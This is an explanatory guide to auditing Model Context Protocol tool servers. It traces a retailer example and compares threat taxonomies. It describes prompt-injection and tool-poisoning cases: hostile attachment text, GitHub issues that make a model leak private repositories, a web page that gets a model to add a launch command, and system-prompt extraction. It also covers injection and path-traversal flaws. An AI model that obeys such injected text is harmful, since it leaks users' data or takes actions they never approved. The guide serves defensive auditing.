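# Attack surfaces and audit scope for tool servers used with language-model clients

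## What passes between a tool server, a client and a model?

A tool server is a program that gives a language-model application functions to run and data to read. A language model only takes in and produces text, so the application around it has to carry out actions such as searching a company's support tickets or closing one. A tool server packages these abilities so that many applications can use them. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced in November 2024 and gave to a foundation a year later. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), though automated builds probably inflate that number. Claude's directory listed a little over 950 servers at the time.

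The client is the application that runs the model and connects to tool servers, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. MCP documents call this application the "host" and use "client" for a connector inside it, with one connector per server. In an example from the overview in Model Context Protocol (2026), the editor Visual Studio Code creates one connector for a server run by the error-tracking company Sentry and another for a server that reads local files. The distinction rarely matters to an auditor, and from here on "client" means the whole application.

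For each reply, the client assembles the model's context, which is the text it passes to the model. The context usually opens with a system prompt, the instructions that the client's developer places before the user's messages. It also holds the conversation so far and whatever the tool servers have supplied. A program can leak only text that has reached it, so an audit has to begin by establishing who wrote each piece of the context and where it went.

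In the invented example used throughout, a retailer offers its customers a chat assistant, which is the client. The retailer's developers have written a system prompt with refund rules. These include that the assistant may grant refunds of up to $80 without a manager and should not tell customers the limit. The assistant connects to a support-desk server that a separate ticketing company wrote and operates for many retailers. The server offers the tools `search_tickets`, `read_attachment` and `close_ticket`. A customer types, "Did you get the receipt I sent for order 4471?"

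### One request, step by step

Before the model can use any tool, the client needs to know what tools exist. It sends the server a `tools/list` message, and the server answers with a definition of each tool. One entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_tickets",
  "description": "Find support tickets by order number or keyword.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
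      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Order number or words to look for"
      }
    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

The ticketing company wrote the entire tool description, which consists of the tool's name, the explanatory text and the schema for the arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the current specification, permits a server to vary its list of tools with the caller's authorization, so a retailer with a read-only key might never receive `close_ticket`. An auditor who fetches the list with one set of credentials may therefore miss tools that other callers receive.

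Next, the client puts the tool descriptions into the model's context, typically after merging the lists from every server it has connected to. The ticketing company's descriptions are then in the same input as the retailer's refund rules and the customer's question. The customer may never see these descriptions. The specification recommends that clients show users which tools the model has, but a client can do this by listing only the tools' names.

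*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to Model Context Protocol (MCP) systems, points out that a tool's description is free text which the protocol does not validate, and that the descriptions inside its argument schema also reach the model. An attacker who can write to any of these descriptions can try to steer the model, an attack known as tool poisoning. *MCP-38* also states that the specification requires clients to present all available tools to the model, but the current MCP overview lets applications decide how to manage context and suggests that clients with many servers load tools as needed. What the model received on a given occasion therefore depends on the client, and the auditor has to capture it from the running application.

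The model then outputs a tool call with the name `search_tickets` and the argument "4471". It could have drawn on anything in the context to write the call. The client intercepts this output before anything happens outside the model, and a person can step in at this point. The specification recommends that someone always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks. Both are recommendations ("should" rather than "must" in the specification), so a client can omit them and still conform.

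If nobody objects, the client sends the call to the server:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_tickets",
    "arguments": { "query": "4471" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "retail-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
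      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The model supplied the tool name and the arguments, and the client's code supplied the rest. The ticketing company can read all of it. Over a network, the method, the tool name and any argument that the server's developer has marked for copying also travel in HTTP headers, which load balancers and gateways can read without opening the message body. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way.

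The server then checks the input and what this caller may see, queries the ticket database with its own credentials and returns a result. No language model takes part in this step unless the server's developer has built one in. The server cannot tell from the message whether a model composed the call or a tester typed it by hand, so its access checks must not depend on the model.

The result goes back to the client, which adds it to the context. It contains the text of a ticket, written by the customer and sent by the server, with a note that the customer attached a file. The model produces a second call, this time to `read_attachment`, and the cycle repeats. The file's contents come from whoever made it, possibly someone neither company has dealt with. Error messages take the same route. Clients should pass them to the model so that it can correct the call and retry, which means a careless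 error message also ends up in the context. Finally the model writes an answer to the customer, who may see none of the earlier steps, depending on the client's interface.

### Why the system prompt does not normally reach the server

The `tools/call` message has fields for a tool name, arguments and some metadata, but none for the system prompt, the customer's question or the earlier conversation. This is deliberate. The Model Context Protocol architecture page lists among its design principles that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. If a customer gets the retailer's assistant to recite the $80 limit, the ticketing server is probably not the source, since it would not normally have received that number.

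The previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), described the protocol as intentionally limiting what servers can see of prompts, but said in the same passage that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Prompt text is most likely to reach a server through the arguments of a tool call. Suppose `close_ticket` took a free-text "reason". The model might fill it with "refund under the $80 limit, no manager needed", and a line of the system prompt would then be in the ticketing company's logs without any attack.

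The server may also hold the system prompt from the start. One company may write both the server and the client. Besides tools, MCP servers can offer resources (data for the client to read) and prompts (reusable templates for interacting with a model), and the official overview lists system prompts as an example of what these templates can contain. If the retailer stored its refund rules as a template on the ticketing server, it would make as much sense to look for them there as in the client. An auditor can quickly find out by asking the client's developers where the system prompt comes from.

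Under the current specification, a server can also supply usage instructions, which clients can add to the system prompt. A client sends a `server/discover` message to ask which protocol versions and capabilities the server supports. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply has an optional `instructions` field for natural-language guidance to models on how to use the server. The documentation for the official C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class DiscoverResult*, suggests including this text in a system prompt as one way to use it. The Model Context Protocol Ruby kit gives the example instruction "Use the tools of this server as a last resort".

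Servers must implement `server/discover`, but they need not fill in the instructions. Clients need not send the message, and a client that receives instructions can put them outside the system prompt or drop them. If a client does add them to its system prompt, the prompt contains text from two sources. For example, if the retailer's assistant appends the ticketing company's instructions to its refund rules and a tester later extracts the whole prompt, part of the extracted text is what the ticketing company gives any client that asks for it. A tester should first fetch the instructions directly from the server to know which part that is.

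The same reply can include the server's name and version. These are self-reported, and the specification warns clients not to rely on them for security decisions.

### Local and remote servers

The messages are the same wherever the server runs, but its location affects how they travel and who can access them.

The client starts a local server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two communicate over stdio. According to the Model Context Protocol page on this transport, the client writes messages to the server's standard input and reads replies from its standard output, one message per line. The server can also write log lines to a separate error stream, which the client may capture, forward or ignore, so anything sensitive in those lines can end up in the client's logs. A local server typically serves one client. Unless someone has confined it, it runs with the permissions of the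 account that launched it, so a file-reading server can open any file that user can open.

A remote server runs as an independent process and accepts connections from many clients. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* defines a transport in which the client sends each message to the server's single web address as a separate HTTP POST request. Callers can identify themselves with tokens or keys. MCP recommends obtaining the tokens through OAuth, the widely used standard for granting one program limited access to an account on another. The support-desk server is remote and has to keep one retailer's tickets separate from another's on every request, a problem that a file server on one person's laptop mostly does not have.

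An HTTP server can run locally, for example on a developer's laptop. The specification has rules for this case, such as that the server should accept connections only from the machine it runs on. If an audit plan describes a server only as "local", readers can't tell which of the two transports it uses.

### What the revision of 28 July 2026 changed

MCP was first designed for a single application talking to a single server process over stdio, where a long-lived connection made sense, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), written for the foundation that now hosts the protocol. Over HTTP, the same design required a handshake in which the client sent an `initialize` message and the server replied with a session identifier. The client then attached that identifier to every later request. One machine usually held the session's data in memory, so all of the client's requests had to go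 to that machine. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* describes this as a hard barrier for the company's own cloud deployments.

The new revision removes both the handshake and the protocol-level session. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), writing for the maintainers in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, explain that each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it. The `_meta` block in the call above holds this information. The Model Context Protocol base specification also forbids servers to treat an open connection, or a running stdio process, as equivalent to a conversation, because a client may send unrelated requests over it. A server that relies on the connection to remember "the current customer" between calls now breaks this rule and may well serve one customer's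 data to another.

Servers still sometimes need to continue earlier work, so they issue a state handle, an identifier that the server returns in one result and accepts as an argument in later calls. If `search_tickets` found 300 tickets, it could return the first 20 along with a handle for the search, and the model would include the handle in its next call to get 20 more. The specification's example is a shopping basket. The protocol has no special concept of a handle, so it is passed as an ordinary string in both results and arguments.

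For an auditor, the change is in where the identifier travels. The old session identifier travelled in an HTTP header, outside the model's context. A handle passes through the context, where the model can copy it into the wrong call or repeat it to the user, and an outsider who gets hold of one can try it against the server. Soria Parra and Delimarsky see this visibility as an advantage because the model can carry a handle from one tool to another. That is probably convenient, but more readers than before can see an identifier that may unlock stored data.

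The way a server asks the user questions also changed. If `close_ticket` needs a confirmation, the server can no longer send its own request to the client. Instead, it returns an interim result that lists what it needs, and the client gathers the answers and repeats the original call with them attached. The benefit, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' post on the release candidate, is that every such question now traces back to something the user or the user's agent started.

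Sampling lets a server send a prompt to the client, which runs it on its model and returns the output. This gives servers a channel to the model that tool calls do not provide, and one setting asks the client to add context from connected servers to the prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists sampling as deprecated, along with two lesser features, and recommends that servers call a model provider directly instead. A support-desk server that did this to summarize long tickets, for example, would have its own model and quite possibly its own system prompt, and an auditor would have to examine those as part of the server.

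Deprecated features keep working for at least twelve months, so sampling will appear in audits well into 2027, as will old servers. A client that supports both generations of the protocol should try `server/discover` first on a stdio server and fall back to the old handshake if it gets no recognizable answer. The same client may have a session with one server but not with another, so the auditor needs to note each connection's protocol version before deciding what to test.

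## How is a flaw assigned to the server, the client or the model?

Suppose a tester finds that the retailer's assistant has shown a customer another person's address. The model wrote the reply, the client displayed it, and the server may have supplied the address. Where a leak appears is therefore weak evidence of who has to fix it. If different companies own the three parts, each has a reason to blame the others.

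Three questions settle most cases:

1. Does the flaw reproduce with a hand-written request and no model?
2. Does it disappear when the tester replaces only the client or only the model?
3. Which party can first prevent it?

This test is a synthesis that no standards body has adopted. The first two questions apply ordinary fault-finding to tool servers. The third is where a defence belongs, which Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) also ask in *MCP-DPT*, a taxonomy of attacks on MCP systems.

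### Answering the three questions

For the first question, the tester sends the server a `tools/call` message by hand and reads the raw reply. If the reply contains the other person's address, the server is at fault, and changing the system prompt or the model won't fix it. The tester should use the same credentials as the client, since an administrator's key may have permission to read more data.

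The tester can also stand in for the server and send hand-written replies to the client, because some client flaws can be triggered without a model too. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite CVE-2025-6514 (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), a flaw that let a malicious server run code on the client's machine even when the model behaved correctly. In both kinds of test, the flaw belongs to the program that misbehaves while the tester plays the other side.

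To assign a flaw that does need a model, the tester changes one component and keeps everything else the same. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four types of tool poisoning on seven clients, all but one using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the outcomes differed between clients. They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their design shows that the client makes a difference, but it doesn't quite support that comparison because they barely varied the model.

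To measure how much the model contributes to a flaw, the tester has to swap the model while keeping the client fixed. Some products tie a model to a client, so the tester has to rebuild the context in a small test program with the same system prompt and tool descriptions but a different model. Models also answer differently from one run to the next, so a single clean run after a swap is weak evidence that the original model was at fault. A clean result can also hide a flaw in the server, because a more cautious model might never call the leaky tool.

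The third question is which party has both the authority and the information to stop the flaw earliest. The protocol's documentation already assigns this duty for some flaws. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a server must not accept tokens issued for other services or treat possession of a state handle as authentication. A client must check the login addresses that servers send it, reject dangerous types such as `javascript:` links, and never open an address through a command shell. Where such a rule exists, the auditor can cite it instead of arguing about who should act.

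### Five findings at the support desk

The table applies the questions to five findings that a tester might make in the retailer's system.

| Finding | Hand-written request, no model | Only the client or model replaced | First party able to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` returns another retailer's tickets to a caller who presents that retailer's state handle | Reproduces | Persists | Ticketing company |
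| The assistant repeats an internal file path from an error message | Reproduces | The path stays in the server's reply, whatever the customer sees | Ticketing company |
| The assistant tells a customer about the $80 limit | Does not reproduce | Disappears with a client that has a different system prompt; may disappear with another model | Retailer |
| Text in an attachment makes the assistant close an unrelated ticket | Does not reproduce, since the server correctly returns the file and carries out a valid call | May disappear with either | Retailer |
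| After an update, the description of `search_tickets` tells the model to include the customer's home address in every search | The text shows up in `tools/list`, but the leak needs a model | May disappear with either | Ticketing company, unless it is the attacker |

The state handle flaw is easy to assign to the server. The server issued the handle and can identify the retailer from the caller's token, so it can refuse a request from the wrong one. The best-practice guidance recommends storing each handle with the identity of the user it belongs to.

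A tester could easily attribute the exposed file path to the wrong component, because it first appears in the chat window. An attacker with a key could get the same error message without opening the assistant. The retailer could filter error messages as an extra safeguard, but the ticketing company has to stop sending the path.

For the $80 limit, the tester first has to check whether the ticketing server holds the refund rules in a template or in its instructions. If it doesn't, the finding is the retailer's, because the retailer chose to put the number in the prompt, even though another model might be less likely to reveal it. The retailer could instead enforce the limit in the code that issues refunds, so that the model never receives the number and can't repeat it.

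The attachment case is less clear-cut. If the tester swaps the model and the new one ignores the hostile text, the old model was part of the cause. But the retailer still had the first chance to prevent the damage, for example by asking the customer to confirm before `close_ticket` runs. The model's provider can only make the model less likely to obey such text. The audit report could reasonably assign the flaw to the client and name the model as a contributing cause. A flaw belongs to the model alone if it recurs when the model is used in other clients and no sensible control in the client would have stopped it. Consistently misreading dates in tickets might be such a flaw.

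The poisoned description should produce two findings, one against the server and one against the client. If an intruder tampered with the ticketing company's release, the company can restore the text. If the company is hostile, the retailer can't rely on it for a fix and has to compare new descriptions with the ones it approved before passing them to the model. The retailer needs that check in both cases, so a client without it has a separate flaw.

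### MCP-DPT's six layers

Rostamzadeh and colleagues collected MCP attacks from the literature and sorted them by where a defence must be placed, whereas most earlier taxonomies sort them by technique or by the stage at which they occur. They assign each attack a primary layer, the earliest point at which someone has enough authority and visibility to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if the first fails.

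Their worked example is the rug pull, in which a server behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. The primary defence is at the registry, the catalogue where people find and install servers, and at the approval stage. Checks there can only examine what the server declares about itself at the time. The host is the secondary defence because only it can observe the malicious behaviour, which starts later, when the tool runs.

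The taxonomy has 49 attacks in six layers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also judged which of the attacks each of 13 defence products could address.

| Primary layer | Attacks | Examples | Highest coverage by one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 9 | Prompt injection, prompt leakage | 44% (MCIP-Guardian, MCP-Guard) |
| Host application | 13 | Credential theft, endpoint exposure | 38% (MCP-Gateway) |
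| Client software kit | 11 | Server code leakage, schema inconsistency | 36% (MCP-Guardian, MCP-Defender, AIM-MCP) |
| Server and tool execution | 6 | Insecure authentication, function return injection | 50% (MCP-Guardian, ToolHive) |
| Transport and network | 4 | Interception, rebinding a name to another address | 50% (MCP-Gateway) |
| Registry and supply chain | 6 | Tool poisoning, tool shadowing | 100% (ToolHive) |

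In the support-desk example, the client consists of the host application and the client software kit, so MCP-DPT makes the client primarily responsible for 24 of the 49 attacks and the server for six.

The percentages are easy to overinterpret. They give the share of a layer's attacks that a product is positioned to detect, block or constrain, but Rostamzadeh and colleagues ran no attacks to check these judgements. The transport layer has only four attacks, so changing one judgement changes a product's score by 25 points. Some of the numbers also conflict. The text puts every product except MCP-Gateway at zero for transport, while the summary table gives MCP-Guard and AIM-MCP 25% each. ToolHive has a perfect registry score, but the attack-by-attack grid credits it with none of the six registry attacks.

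Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that defences concentrate on tools, which are easy to inspect, and provide little coverage of the transport and the host. They may well be right, since even the summary table shows no transport coverage for 10 of the 13 products. However, these figures are not a sound basis for choosing a product.

### Doubtful placements

The three questions support many of MCP-DPT's placements, such as insecure server authentication under the server. A few look wrong.

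Server code leakage is the clearest example of a flaw assigned to the wrong component. In this attack, a server's debugging output reveals file paths, and the attacker uses them to request source code. MCP-DPT assigns the flaw to the client software kit, but it belongs to the server. The attacker can send the requests by hand, the attack still works if the client or the model is replaced, and the client's developers can't switch off debugging on someone else's server.

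Endpoint exposure means that a locally installed server accepts connections from the whole network instead of only from its own machine. MCP-DPT assigns this flaw to the host, but a hand-written request from a second computer reproduces it, and the server's developer normally chooses the default address. The best-practice guidance also tells the developers of local servers to use stdio or to restrict access to the HTTP connection, for example with a token. The host is still a good secondary layer of defense, because the client launches the server process and could confine it.

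For anyone testing whether an assistant reveals its instructions, the placement of prompt leakage matters most. MCP-DPT assigns it to the model provider, presumably because a model's training affects how readily it recites hidden text. But the client's developers decide what the system prompt contains before the model sees it, so by MCP-DPT's definition of a primary layer, they come first and the model provider second. The category also includes the extraction of tool schemas, which are rarely secret.

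MCP-DPT assigns tool poisoning to the registry. This makes sense for a server that people install from a registry, because a check there protects everyone who installs it. But the retailer connected directly to the ticketing company's server, without a registry. In a deployment like that, the first independent check on the tool description is in the client.

### How two other taxonomies divide the same flaws

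Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *MCPSECBENCH*, define what a secure MCP system would look like and treat every departure from the definition as an attack. Their condition for the protocol is

Received(*m*) ⟹ Sent(*m*)

Any message that a client or server receives must come from an authenticated counterpart and arrive unaltered. Any prompt that the client processes must be free of malicious injection and lead to tool calls that fit the user's intent. A server may run only verified tools, and their responses must not breach safety constraints. On the host, every operation with side effects must be authorized, and the configuration must meet a security baseline.

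These conditions define four attack surfaces (client, protocol, server and host), and Yang and colleagues assign 17 attacks to them. The model is not a separate surface, and its choice of tools falls under the client's condition.

A failed condition doesn't always identify the party that should act. When the support-desk server returns a customer's attachment containing hostile instructions, the server's condition fails because the response breaches a safety constraint, even though the server returned exactly the file the customer uploaded. MCPSecBench lists this attack, indirect prompt injection, as server-side, which correctly describes where the text came from but doesn't help determine who should stop it.

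Some of its placements are also inconsistent. The results table lists "vulnerable server" under the host, although the example is a command-injection bug in a server, probably because the damage occurs on the host machine. The benchmark description groups the same attack with the server evaluations. It also lists schema inconsistencies as a host problem, while the table lists them under the client.

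Huang and colleagues assign threats to five components: the host and client together, the model, the server, external data stores, and the authorization server that issues access tokens. They list 57 threats and classify each with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme with categories such as spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. The server has the most threats, with 19, followed by the model with 13. Listing the authorization server and the data stores separately helps an auditor, because different companies often run them.

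The data-store component, however, mixes flaws in the store with flaws in the programs that use it. For instance, it includes SQL injection, which has to be fixed in the program that builds the query, usually the tool server. Tool poisoning appears under both the model and the data stores, but the text calls it a client-side vulnerability. That label is reasonable because, although the server runs the tool, the harm starts when the client passes an unchecked description to the model.

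| Flaw | MCP-DPT | MCPSecBench | Five-component model | Three questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tool description | Registry | Server | Model and data stores | Whoever controls the text, plus the client for a missing check |
| Leaked system prompt | Model provider | Not listed | Model, as disclosure of sensitive information | Client |
| Hostile text in a tool's result | Server | Server | Data stores | Client, unless the server's operator wrote the text |
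| Published schema differs from what the server accepts | Client | Client or host | Client | Server, unless the client kept an old copy |

Under all three taxonomies, the flaw in the last row would probably be assigned to the client, but a hand-written request suggests that it belongs to the server. If the ticketing server publishes one schema and enforces another, a tester can show the mismatch with two messages and no client.

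Most threat categories in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describe a failed control, such as missing integrity checks or insufficient logging. Either the server or the client can fail in those ways, so the categories work better as a checklist than as a way to assign responsibility.

An auditor can still use any of these lists to look for attacks that nobody has considered. But a report can mislead readers if it calls a flaw "server-side" without naming the taxonomy, because they will probably assume that the server's developer must fix it.

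### The dispute over local server commands

In 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed in public about who owns a flaw. It concerned how clients start local servers.

To start a local MCP server, an application gives the official MCP software kit a command and its arguments. The kit runs the command as a subprocess and tries to connect to it as an MCP server. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but only after the command has run. This is harmless while the application's developer chooses the command, but an outsider who can choose it can run anything on the application's machine.

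ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers first noticed this behaviour in GPT Researcher, an application that let users configure their own local server. They suspected an adapter from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a systemic vulnerability because the official kits behave the same way in every supported language, and every project built on them inherits this behaviour. The company estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable, but this figure measures possible exposure. The direct evidence is narrower but still serious, since the researchers ran commands on six live production platforms. They also list ten affected products with CVE numbers and rate nine of the cases as critical.

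OX Security wanted a fix in the kits. It proposed that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list, or at least that the kit require an explicit setting before it runs arbitrary commands. A change in one place would protect everyone downstream. The researchers told ITPro that tens of thousands of developers, most of whom are not security engineers, can't each be expected to discover the danger alone.

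Anthropic answered that the behaviour was expected. According to ITPro, it told the researchers that this was not a valid vulnerability because a user has to approve the change to the configuration file. According to OX Security, Anthropic also called the execution model a secure default and said that developers were responsible for sanitizing input. bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that LangChain and Microsoft took the same position. LangChain held application authors responsible for checking input, while makers of code editors expected users to trust only workspaces they had reason to trust.

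The security vendor ARMO supports this side with a comparison to Git, the version-control program. Git runs scripts from a "hooks" directory, and nobody calls that a vulnerability. CVE-2024-32002 was a vulnerability because a crafted repository could write into that directory while a user was copying the repository, which let untrusted input reach a place that runs code.

Neither side's argument covers all the cases. Anthropic's point about user approval applies when a person edits a configuration file on a laptop. It doesn't apply to LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, where OX Security found that an outsider could submit a configuration over the network without logging in, so the attacker was the only person who could approve the command. It also doesn't apply to the code editor Windsurf, where a hostile web page led the model to add an entry to the editor's MCP configuration, and the editor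 ran the new command without asking the user.

OX Security's technical account, however, labels a fixed launch command as intended behaviour and one filled with user input as bad practice, although the kit is identical in both cases. One of its case studies also shows that the proposed fix would be hard to get right. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building agents, had already restricted which programs could run, but the researchers got around this with an option of a permitted program. A list of allowed programs would therefore also have to specify the exact arguments.

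The answers to the three questions place the flaw in the application in most of these cases. On the hosted platforms, a hand-written request reproduces the flaw without any model. Another application can use the same kit safely if it never accepts launch commands from outsiders. The application's developer is the first party that knows where a command came from, whereas the kit receives only a string. In the Windsurf case, the model contributed by following instructions on the web page, but the editor let the model change a file that starts programs.

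It is still fair to criticize the kit for making a dangerous mistake easy and giving no warning. An auditor could record this as a design weakness, separate from the vulnerability in each application. "Systemic" is a reasonable word for an error that so many developers made in the same way, even if each of them has to fix it in their own application.

### What the MCP project counts as a vulnerability

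The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project publishes its security policy in SECURITY.md, in its specification repository. According to the project's summary, flaws in the specification or the official kits count as vulnerabilities if they allow, for example, injection, authorization bypass, token leakage or access to another customer's data. The full policy also lists intended behaviours that the project does not treat as vulnerabilities.

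The kit does not protect the client and the server from each other over a local stdio connection. A malicious server already runs code on the machine, because the client started it, and a malicious client already controls the process it created. The project therefore treats a flaw as an ordinary bug if it only lets one of them crash, stall or overload the other. The flaw is in scope as a security issue if an attacker can reach the same code over a remote connection, or if it lets a program escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the program can touch. Anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce that restriction themselves, because stdio is not a sandbox.

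This rule covers two programs that already trust each other. In OX Security's report, the attacker is usually a third party who can write the launch command, so the rule alone doesn't settle the dispute. According to ITPro, Anthropic updated its policy after the report to advise caution with stdio adapters and to make developers responsible for securing the code.

The project had already assigned part of the problem to clients. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), a standard proposed in July 2025, covers clients that let users install a local server with one click. The client must show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for explicit approval. Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve a malicious command anyway. The rule would have helped in a case like Windsurf's if the editor had applied it to commands that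 the model adds. It would not protect a hosted platform where the attacker fills in the form.

Some findings belong to the protocol or its development kits, and the auditor has to report these to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project. When maintainers receive a report about one kit, they check whether the other official kits share the flaw. They take defects in the specification to its maintainers. The project's Security Interest Group takes topics that don't fit a single repository and passes them to the group responsible.

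### The GitHub server case

In the dispute over launch commands, investigators could identify one program that should have behaved differently. Assigning the flaw is harder in a demonstration from May 2025, because every component did roughly what its makers had built it to do.

The security company Invariant Labs connected an assistant to GitHub's official MCP server, using an access token that covered a user's public and private repositories. The researchers, acting as the attacker, posted an issue in the public repository with instructions aimed at the model. When the user asked the assistant to look at the open issues, the model read the malicious issue and followed its instructions. It fetched information from a private repository and published it in a pull request on the public one.

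If a tester repeats the calls by hand with the same token, the server returns the issue and the private files, and opens the pull request. The token permits all of this, so the first question reveals no flaw in the server's code. The second shows that the leak depends on both the model and the client, because it doesn't happen if the model ignores the issue or if the client confines each conversation to one repository.

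The user, or whoever administers the account, had the first chance to prevent the attack, by issuing a token for the public repository alone. The client had the next chance, because it can detect that private data is about to go somewhere public and ask the user before continuing. Asking is a weaker control than it seems, because users may not read what they approve. Huang and colleagues describe approval fatigue, the habit of approving frequent requests without reading them, and note that some clients display long arguments so that users must scroll horizontally to read them. The model comes last because, although one that resists the attacker's text more often makes the attack less likely, the token would still give the next attempt access to the private repositories.

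The taxonomies classify this case differently. Huang and colleagues list "cross-repository data theft" under the server and describe it as unauthorized access, although here the token authorized every read. MCP-DPT has a closer match under the host, "unauthorized resource invocation", which covers inducing an agent to use data outside the user's intended scope. In MCPSecBench, the case would be indirect prompt injection, on the server side.

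Chains like this can also cross several servers. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes an attack by the security company Cyata that combined Anthropic's official servers for Git and local files. Hostile content in a repository steered the model's use of both until the attacker could run code. Stanley stresses that each tool looks reasonable on its own. A tester should still test this claim by sending each server hand-written requests, since a missing check in one server can easily go unnoticed in a long chain.

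Server makers have started to specify which flaws they cover. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* applies to a server that connects to Vault, the company's product for storing secrets. Its threat model excludes vulnerabilities inherent in the underlying language model but includes rug pulls and tool shadowing, in which a malicious server overrides a trusted server's tools. This division is sensible for a server maker, but an auditor who followed it and examined only the server would miss most of the GitHub case.

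The support desk could have the same problem. If the retailer's key can read every customer's tickets, a hostile attachment might lead the assistant to fetch someone else's ticket and repeat it in the chat. The ticketing server would receive a valid request from the retailer and could not identify the customer who was typing. To prevent this, the ticketing company would have to offer tokens limited to one customer, and the retailer would have to use them. Until the company offers them, the auditor should record their absence as a flaw in the server, and the lack of a check on whose ticket the assistant opens as a flaw in the client.

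## Which vulnerabilities belong to the tool server?

If a tester can reproduce a flaw with a hand-written request, the server needs the fix. PortSwigger's tutorial *MCP server vulnerabilities* describes an MCP server as a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them. The server therefore has the same vulnerabilities as any other API, plus a few that come from the protocol.

Hostile input can reach a server in two ways. Someone with network access, and a key if the server requires one, can call it directly. An attacker can also write text that a model reads, such as a support ticket, and the model copies part of it into a tool call. This second call comes from a legitimate client with valid credentials. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, concludes that servers must treat every argument as untrusted.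 The rule is sound, although the document was one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force and expired in December 2026.

A cautious model doesn't remove the need for a tool server to validate its arguments. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for flaws in server code and then tries to make a model trigger them. They note that models sometimes rewrite openly malicious arguments, which makes attacks through a model harder but doesn't affect an attacker who can call the server directly. A local server that uses stdio has only one direct caller, the client that started it, but the arguments can still contain text from a hostile web page.

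### Arguments that reach a database, a shell, a file or the network

Injection happens when a server pastes an argument into a command for another program. The developer assumes that the argument will be an ordinary value, such as an order number. If it contains SQL, the language of most databases, it becomes part of the query:

```python
# Unsafe: the argument becomes part of the SQL text
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE order_no = '" + query + "'")

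# Safe: the database receives the argument separately, as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM tickets WHERE order_no = ?", (query,))
```

Placeholders like the one in the second version work only for values. If callers can choose a table or database by name, the server has to check the name against a list of permitted ones.

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran live tests on 414 internet-facing servers and found the unsafe pattern in lectorium-corpus-mcp, a document-search server. An argument containing an always-true condition produced a much larger response than a normal search. The maintainer has released a patch.

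Shell injection is usually worse, because a shell can start any program. Sun and colleagues found an example in bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop inside an isolated environment called a container. One of its 16 tools writes a file to a path that the caller chooses. The server inserted that path into a shell command and ran it with administrator rights, so a path containing shell syntax could start a second command and take over the container. The tool's description did not indicate this. A server can write a file through operating system functions, without a shell. If it has to run another program, it should pass the arguments as a list and, as the Flowise case showed, also restrict the options.

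A tool server that has its own model has one more place where prompts can be injected. According to Padilla, a server called frootai inserted callers' input directly into its system prompt, and text injected there appeared in the model's replies. Padilla calls this full control over the prompt, but the replies show only that the injected text reached the model. Even so, the server's developer was responsible for separating callers' input from the instructions.

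Path traversal is possible when a server assumes that a file name will stay inside the intended folder. If `read_attachment` joins the caller's file name to the path of an attachments folder, a name containing `../` can lead to the server's configuration. Depending on the tool, the caller may be able to read, overwrite or delete any file that the server's account can access. The server should resolve the final path, including any links, and then check that it lies inside the permitted folder. Padilla also reports path traversal through pagination cursors, which a server issues so that a client can request the next page of results. Developers may forget to check these cursors because the server created them, but the caller can change them before sending them back.

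In server-side request forgery, the caller gives the server a web address, and the server fetches it from inside a network that the caller can't reach. The developer assumed the address would lead to a public site. The usual target is a cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a virtual machine can obtain credentials. The Model Context Protocol's best-practice guidance discusses request forgery mainly as an attack by a malicious server on a client, so someone auditing the server can easily overlook it.

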